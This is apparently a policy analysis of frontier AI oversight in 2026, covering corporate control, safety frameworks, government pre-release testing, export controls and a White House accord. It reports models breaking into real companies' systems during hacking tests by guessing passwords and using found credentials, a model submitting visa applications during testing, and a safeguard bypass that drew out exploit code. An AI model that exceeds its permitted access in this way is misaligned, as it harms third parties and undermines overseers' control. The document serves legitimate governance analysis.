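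The framework mentions the board only as the overseer of "product and regulatory compliance". Zuckerberg chairs the board, is Meta's chief executive, and controls a majority of the shareholder votes through shares with ten votes each. The framework gives him no part in approving a model, but he could presumably settle any disagreement between the two officers, and the directors who might object need his votes to be re-elected.

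### Musk's control of SpaceX

Musk's position is even stronger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, states that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company's stock market listing that month. His Class B shares have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* lists his roles as chief executive, chief technical officer and chair of the nine-member board.

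Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk from SpaceX's board or from his posts as chief executive and chair. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), critics of this arrangement point out that Musk would have to vote against himself to be fired. SpaceX is also a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so its board does not need a majority of independent directors.

SpaceX added an independent director, the venture capitalist Roelof Botha, less than a week after the listing. He joined the audit committee, which at many companies is where directors hear about serious risks. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) notes that he was PayPal's chief financial officer when Musk ran that company, more than two decades ago. That history doesn't make him a poor director, but he would need unusual determination to challenge Musk over an AI model, and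 he could not win a shareholder vote against him.

Musk's pay gives him another reason to move fast. In March 2026 SpaceX granted him about 302 million shares that vest in stages if the company reaches set market values and builds very large data centres in space. He can vote these shares before they vest. A long safety delay at xAI would probably make the market value targets harder to reach.

### What changed in xAI's framework

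Musk already controlled xAI, so the merger didn't change who had the final say, but the published rules did change. The table compares the framework that xAI (2025) issued at the end of December, five weeks before the merger, with the one that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, shortly after the listing.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits for release | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | None |
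| Checks on compliance | "Risk owners" carry out periodic audits | Ongoing legal and compliance reviews |
| Staff concerns | Anonymous reports of breaches, with protection from retaliation | Staff can escalate incidents, with no mention of protection |
| Condition for further development | None stated | The company must judge the risks acceptable |
| Attackers that security should stop | Those not backed by a state | Also insiders and state-backed groups |

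Neither version identifies the person who approves a release. The newer version's governance section is two sentences long, even shorter than Google's. It also refers to risk tiers and thresholds without giving any.

The loss of the numerical limit on dishonesty matters less than the loss of the limit on dangerous biology and chemistry questions. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same dishonesty limit, argued that MASK, the test used for that limit, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could also have given dishonest answers nearly half the time and still passed. But if a model had answered 1 in 10 of the dangerous biology and chemistry questions, anyone who saw the result could have said that xAI should not release it. Under the June rules, the same result would be one input into an "overall judgment".

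Other changes improve the policy, at least as written. The new condition on development fills a gap that METR had noted. The company also added large-scale manipulation to its list of main risks and now promises a full assessment at least once a year. Much of the new wording comes from the EU's Code of Practice, so European rules probably explain more of the rewrite than the merger does.

Outsiders seem unimpressed by the company's overall record. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

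### Late and missing reports at xAI

The company has missed one of its own deadlines before. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. It dated that version 20 August, about three months late. The draft applied only to models that were not yet in development.

It released Grok 4 during that gap. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had published no safety report with Grok 4 or earlier versions. Yet the company had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' capabilities and its assessments of their risks. It published its first model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, in August with the updated framework.

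The missing Grok 4 report doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests. But if xAI did run them, it chose not to publish the results, which is not much more reassuring.

### The break-ins during tests

In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. The exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Gemini had unintended internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Anthropic reported worse behaviour from its own models.

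Irregular said that it had notified all the relevant developers by late July. What they did next differed considerably.

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026). Its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances", according to Meta's statement, quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). If Meta first heard about the problem from Irregular in late July, it disclosed it within about two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced similar incidents, which made Meta's admission less damaging.

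Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. This was four months after the break-ins and at least seven weeks after Irregular's notice. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said Google had kept quiet for months. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with the testing firm on changes to its procedures. Her statement, as Sabin reports it, does not include the date the companies were told.

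Neither company is known to have delayed a release because of these incidents. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident, but it had a stronger reason to do so because its own containment had failed. In Google's case, an outside tester, Irregular, had left a connection open. Still, Irregular's mistakes don't fully explain why Gemini guessed passwords and used credentials it had found to enter systems without permission. A developer would want to understand that before giving the model to more people.

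Google's written rules were little help here. Its promise to inform governments applies when a model has reached one of the main capability thresholds and poses a material risk that Google hasn't mitigated. A less capable model that breaks into three companies doesn't meet that condition. The framework also allows Google to skip its full assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. Such limited access is usually safer than a public launch, but in a hacking test the model has instructions to attack something, so safety depends heavily on how well the tester has isolated the test environment.

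Meta promises to update a model's safety report promptly if events, such as a major incident, materially change its view of the risk. Meta decides whether a break-in at one company is such an event.

### The case for ordinary corporate oversight

Google and Meta would say they do not need a special body like OpenAI's committee. Google describes its internal governance as "well-established and comprehensive", with responsibilities at every level and legal, compliance and safety reviews that can escalate a problem. Meta requires a risk review before any new launch, and a separate governance team periodically checks how its product teams manage risk. xAI makes the same argument more briefly, citing its legal and compliance reviews.

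This approach has several advantages. A young AI company has to build such departments from nothing, while Google already has teams that attack its own systems to find weaknesses, and security infrastructure that can also protect its models from theft. These departments also have routines that continue when an executive leaves or loses interest in safety. Meta's "Lines of Defense" resemble the Three Lines Model, and its governance team might do much of what Schuett wanted from internal auditors. But the team's independence depends mainly on whether it reports to the board or to management, which the framework doesn't specify.

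There is little public evidence that these departments work as described. Google DeepMind publishes safety reports with test results and plans for safeguards, and Meta issued one for Muse Spark. These reports are good evidence that staff test the models, but much weaker evidence that anyone can stop a launch, because companies publish them for models they have decided to release. Google and Meta, but not SpaceX, also took part in METR's pilot, which is more convincing than a company's description of itself.

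Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a legal, compliance or safety review at Google, Meta or SpaceX held back a frontier model. At OpenAI, by contrast, Kolter has testified under oath about two requested delays. The lack of known cases could have an innocent explanation. Under Google's rules, a model below every threshold is acceptable without further argument. Reviewers may also raise problems early enough for engineers to fix them before anyone has to refuse approval.

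The incidents with Irregular are harder to reconcile with the companies' case. A source told Sabin that the developers and the testing firm had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations about how the tests would run. Catching this didn't require any new science of AI risk. Established risk departments should be best at work like agreeing with a contractor on who switches off the internet connection.

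Legal departments also have a duty to protect the company, which may not be the same as protecting the public. A lawyer who learned about the Gemini break-ins could reasonably have advised Google to tell the affected companies and no one else. Other developers and governments would have wanted to know sooner that models were getting out of tests and into real systems. A committee with safety in its written duties would have been responsible for raising that interest and could have weighed it against the legal risk.

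## Government testing of models before release in the United States and Britain

CAISI and AISI, the American and British bodies that test frontier models, depend on developers for access, and neither can block a release. The US government did use export controls to force two models off the market in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary testing scheme and explicitly barred licensing.

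### What CAISI and AISI can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. CAISI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers, not including Meta.

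NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with few or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and warn the rest of the government. NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI could also put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect.

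Britain founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it power over developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al.), a law firm's briefing on the June order, describes AISI's testing as voluntary but "more institutionalized" than the American scheme.

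AISI is also better funded than CAISI. It has reported a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, whereas Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. These figures are not recent, but the gap is large.

### AISI's tests of Claude models

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the general public. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the results. One part of the evaluation used hacking puzzles in which the model had to break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles.

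The other part was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No one was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

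Anthropic had already restricted Mythos when AISI published these results. They supported its decision, but they are not known to have caused it.

AISI's work on the next models was more directly useful to Anthropic. In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, AISI, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cites this as evidence that the model was safe to release. Anthropic has not published how many of those hours AISI spent or what it found on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much AISI contributed.

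### From the bank meeting to the abandoned signing

Mythos also changed the Trump administration's approach. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, later confirmed on Fox News that the officials had discussed the cyber risks with the bank chiefs, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

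Bessent and Powell had authority over the banks but very little over Anthropic, so it made sense to warn the banks, which were the likely victims. They could do this in time because Anthropic had told the government about the model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's discussions with the government.

Officials then began to consider testing. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models would be tested, worked closely with several agencies on the approach adopted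 in the June order.

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

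Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump spoke with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One of its sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and dismissed the order as something "doomers" wanted. Semafor reported that the three men found allies among economic officials and the vice president's staff, while OpenAI supported the order. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies whose models the scheme could cover.

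Trump privately signed a revised order on 2 June, but the delay had changed little in it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The revised order cut the government's maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to the vice president who now works at BGR, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

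### How the June order works

The order's full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department.
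2. The director of the NSA sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

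The definition of a covered frontier model depends entirely on cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that tended to resist human control, would not qualify on those grounds. The order sets no numerical threshold, and the benchmarks are secret. As the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, this means developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

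The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still meet the terms. The period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. In a staged release like that of Mythos, the government would have more than 30 days to examine the model before the public could use it.

The order includes no instructions for responding to a bad test result. If the government learns that a model can break into well-protected networks, the developer may still release it. Section 3(c) bars officials from reading the testing provisions as permission to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

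That bar applies only to the order's own section on frontier models. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so the order didn't stop officials from using an older law to keep a model off the market.

CAISI has a modest role under the order. It has tested models from five companies, but the order doesn't name it, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The NSA knows much more about attacking computer networks than CAISI does, which is a good reason to put it in charge of a cyber benchmark. But Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers may hesitate to submit their models to an American intelligence agency.

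The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evidence, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none and early access to a powerful model could be commercially valuable.

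### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while a small number of trusted organisations got Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

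The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do the same, including the company's small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but another company could easily check this claim.

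The directive is not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often done this to stop sales of chip technology to certain Chinese buyers, but the directive was the first to apply this method to every foreigner in the world, including those in the United States. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

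Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally, but it obeyed. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases (99.9%, according to CyberScoop). The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, though Fortune (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

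If that account of CAISI's view is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that had led another part of the government to withdraw the product. CAISI has not published its view and may have reached it only after the directive. But government testers had also worked on Fable 5 before release, and they either missed Amazon's technique or didn't think that kind of weakness was serious enough to stop a launch. Officials with the power to act seem to have given more weight to a single report from a company than to the pre-launch testing that the government took part in.

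The episode also made voluntary testing harder for American developers to refuse, because they now know that the Commerce Department can shut down a model at short notice. Anthropic afterwards promised designated agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered much of this anyway, but the shutdown gave it a strong incentive.

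### The framework finished in August

The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The following Tuesday, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

The White House did not publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was expected to contain the rules for early access, such as how the government would keep a model confidential and protect it from theft by insiders. The order had already called for those protections, so the framework probably mainly added details on how to carry them out. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Rozen (2026) wrote that the tests would measure hacking ability,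 but the official she spoke to did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results. It was also unclear whether allied governments could be trusted partners.

The US review doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese trade column that calls this a strange place to draw the line. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release is arguably more valuable for these models than for one like Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off within hours.

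Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the benchmark questions would help developers train for the test and could give attackers ideas. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the framework, judging by what had leaked, seemed to miss many of the main concerns about AI safety. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

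The secrecy also makes it hard to tell which companies have used the framework. The clearest cases of government access in 2026 predate the framework.

| Model | Known government involvement | Framework finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US and British testers tried to break its safeguards before the release on 9 June | No |
| GPT-5.6 | The US government worked closely with OpenAI before the release on 9 July | No |
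| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave the US government access before release, as it announced on 21 July | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies on testing | Yes, but OpenAI's promise doesn't establish that it used the framework |

Attending a briefing is weak evidence that a company is taking part in the scheme, since Nvidia attended and it is mainly a chip company. Publishing a list of the models reviewed, with dates but no test results, would let outsiders see whether the scheme was working at all and would reveal little that an attacker could use.

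### The December warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

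Officials had time to act before the announcement. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US government and confirmed that it was new and valid. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat to the public. AISI is not publicly known to have been involved.

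No published federal rule appears to have required the companies to tell anyone. The June order set up a way to share models and a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the repair of software flaws, but both are voluntary. Anthropic's promises after the Fable shutdown covered jailbreaks and misuse of its models, but not mathematical discoveries made by a model inside the company.

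Keeping the methods secret was sensible, since publishing them could have helped attackers before organisations had time to switch. The companies also accepted some inconvenience by bringing forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. But the two companies decided which government to tell first, how much to reveal and when to tell everyone else. Other countries rely on the same cryptography and depended on Washington to pass on the warning. This worked well this time partly because both companies have close contacts with American officials and chose to come forward. A third developer with the same result could have said nothing, possibly without breaking any rule.

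### Cooperation and dependence

The best argument for voluntary access is that developers give testers better access and help when they cooperate willingly. CAISI gets unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and developers' engineers can help its staff draw out the models' capabilities. A regulator could order a company to deliver a model, but would find it much harder to make its engineers help willingly with testing. Agreements are also quicker to change than laws, which matters when developers release new models every few weeks.

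The Fable shutdown partly supports this argument, because it was clumsy coercion. The government disrupted a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a technique that gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and the eventual fix made the model less useful to people defending their systems. But the directive was clumsy mainly because it was secret and improvised. A law requiring officials to state their evidence and let the company respond would have avoided much of the trouble.

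A drawback of voluntary access is that the developer decides what the testers see and for how long. After the Bletchley summit, most of the companies that had promised early access were reportedly slow to give it. Access has improved since then, but a testing body that expects to need a company's next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. It is even more dependent if it also runs its tests on the company's computing power. Nobody has shown that CAISI or AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but it would be hard for outsiders to notice while CAISI's public reports are on hold.

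Levi and colleagues expect that a company that declines to take part in the American scheme could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner, and Ropes & Gray think that widely used voluntary schemes tend to become standards that everyone has to meet. These pressures should get most large American developers to submit their models. They do much less to stop a company from releasing a model after an alarming test result, because the company has still cooperated by taking part.

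The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessors, who would help catch the NSA's mistakes. But they too would see only the models that developers chose to submit, and they couldn't stop a release. Stopping a release requires a legal power, which Anthropic said the government should have even as it protested against the June directive. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no tool except more private letters like the one it sent to Anthropic.

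## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise to control and audit their frontier models. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX's xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

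"Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the older term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month. Developers then disclosed more cases of their agents getting into outside systems, and the accord became the administration's main response. Unlike the June testing order, which covered what the government may see before a release, the accord covers how companies supervise themselves.

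### The four layers

Mascellino lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
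3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This is close to the Three Lines Model that other industries use, with an outside auditor added.

The internal controls would probably change the least on paper, because all six companies already had safety frameworks. The accord's sentence about hacking goes further than some of those frameworks, including Google's. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported failures of this kind by the time they signed, and no developer can yet guarantee there won't be more. In practice the promise must mean a reasonable effort, and the accord has no measure of what is reasonable.

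An internal team that checks the controls would be a bigger change, since Gomez and colleagues found little sign of such checks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group couldn't easily do this job because it recommends whether to release models and would be checking its own work. Meta's governance team may come closest to being such a team.

Staff at OpenAI had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives brushed the warnings aside so that releases wouldn't slip, according to a New York Times story from the day of the signing that Lau and colleagues summarise. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that this happened months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could dismiss a checking team's warnings just as easily if its head reported only to them. Under the accord the team also reports to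 the board committee, which helps, but Mascellino mentions nothing that would stop management from replacing the team's head.

External audit would make the most difference at SpaceX and Nvidia, which did not take part in METR's pilot. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, and Altman has promised to match that.

OpenAI's board already has a safety committee with the power to halt releases, which the accord doesn't call for. Anthropic's committee would have to come from the board that its trustees help choose, because the trustees aren't directors themselves. Google and Meta would need to create a committee or give an existing one the job. SpaceX would have the most trouble making its committee independent, because Musk's shares elect most of the board.

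None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a condition for pausing. A company could set up all four and still release a model that worried its auditor, as long as the board committee was satisfied that someone had dealt with the problem.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

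The Force appears to rest on the president's authority over his own officials, not on a law giving it power over companies. It can make recommendations to the president, but only an agency with legal powers could order a company to act. None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which shut down Fable 5 in June. The Force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending on 12 February 2027.

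*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and what *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) calls "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

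The Force had dealt with its first case by then. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The leaders then warned all developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They didn't specify a punishment, but after the sudden shutdown of Fable 5, companies have some reason to take even a vague threat from Washington seriously.

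The administration is divided over how much oversight it wants. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews that officials have now used for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michael and David Sacks worry more about slowing companies down. The official designing the incident reporting system is therefore among those most wary of burdening the companies that must use it. He may build a system light enough that developers are willing to use it, but it could also be too light to be useful.

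Kupor told Curi that the worst approach would be to assume a "static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. This is a good argument against writing particular test scores into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring audits and board committees by law, because the accord describes both on a single page without relying on technical details that will soon be outdated.

### The deadlines of 3 December

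The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the Force's leaders and the companies agreed on some. The White House published the dates that evening, and they appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The right-hand column below lists questions that the published commitments don't answer.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | Still open |
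|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who can hire and fire its head |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they can inspect and when they must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon all the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
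| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors that will check whether the company is complying | What happens if there is no meeting |

The deadlines come in a slightly strange order. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet before an auditor has finished anything. This may just reflect what companies can do quickly, but it means that on 31 January a company could have met every deadline without anyone outside the company having tested any of its controls.

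A company could pick as its auditor a research organisation such as METR, which knows how to test models, or an accounting firm, which knows how to check whether people follow procedures. A good audit of the four layers would need both skills. The company will also choose and pay its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditing has the same conflict, and the law there restricts what else an auditor can do for a client. California's new laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors could eventually provide similar safeguards, but the December commitments don't depend on them.

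Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. Neither the accord nor the deadlines, as Mascellino and Stan describe them, commit companies to publish those findings or give them to the Force. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed how much a redacted version can hide. Outsiders will learn very little if a company announces in February only that it has completed an audit.

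The last deadline falls twelve days before the Force's 120 days run out. Clayton should therefore be able to tell the president which companies met the deadlines, though probably not what most of the audits found.

### What could happen to a company that breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), more accurately called it "nonbinding". The accord contains no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. The Seoul commitments had no penalty either, and several companies missed their deadline without any obvious consequence. Embarrassment may work better this time because six companies with a deadline four weeks away are easier to watch than Seoul's twenty, which had nine months.

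Curi reports that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe implications under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about things that matter to them. If an auditor reported to a board committee that the company's monitoring misses most dangerous behaviour, and the company then assured investors that its monitoring works well, shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission would have a document showing that the directors knew better. Five of the six signatories, all except OpenAI, are listed companies or part of one, so their executives have reason to fear such a case.

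Kupor's argument is plausible, but it covers only some failures. Breaking a promise generally isn't fraud if the company meant it at the time. Investors usually have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. A company can reduce its legal risk by saying little or by warning investors in advance. Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited by Basu. Above all, securities law protects investors, so it provides no remedy for a hospital whose systems an agent has broken into. Shareholders may also have no reason to sue over a reckless release if it raises the share price.

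Consumer protection law is a better fit for a broken public promise. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and has used this power against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent safety auditor would be taking a real legal risk. The December deadlines make such a case easier to prove, because a company either has hired an auditor by 31 December or hasn't. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "ensure" good behaviour by its models.

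But Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice chair of the Force, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. Ferguson would know exactly what the companies had promised, but suing one would mean admitting that the president's accord had failed. State attorneys general, who enforce similar consumer laws, have less reason to hold back. Florida is already trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, though that effort doesn't depend on the accord.

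### The blocked Senate bill

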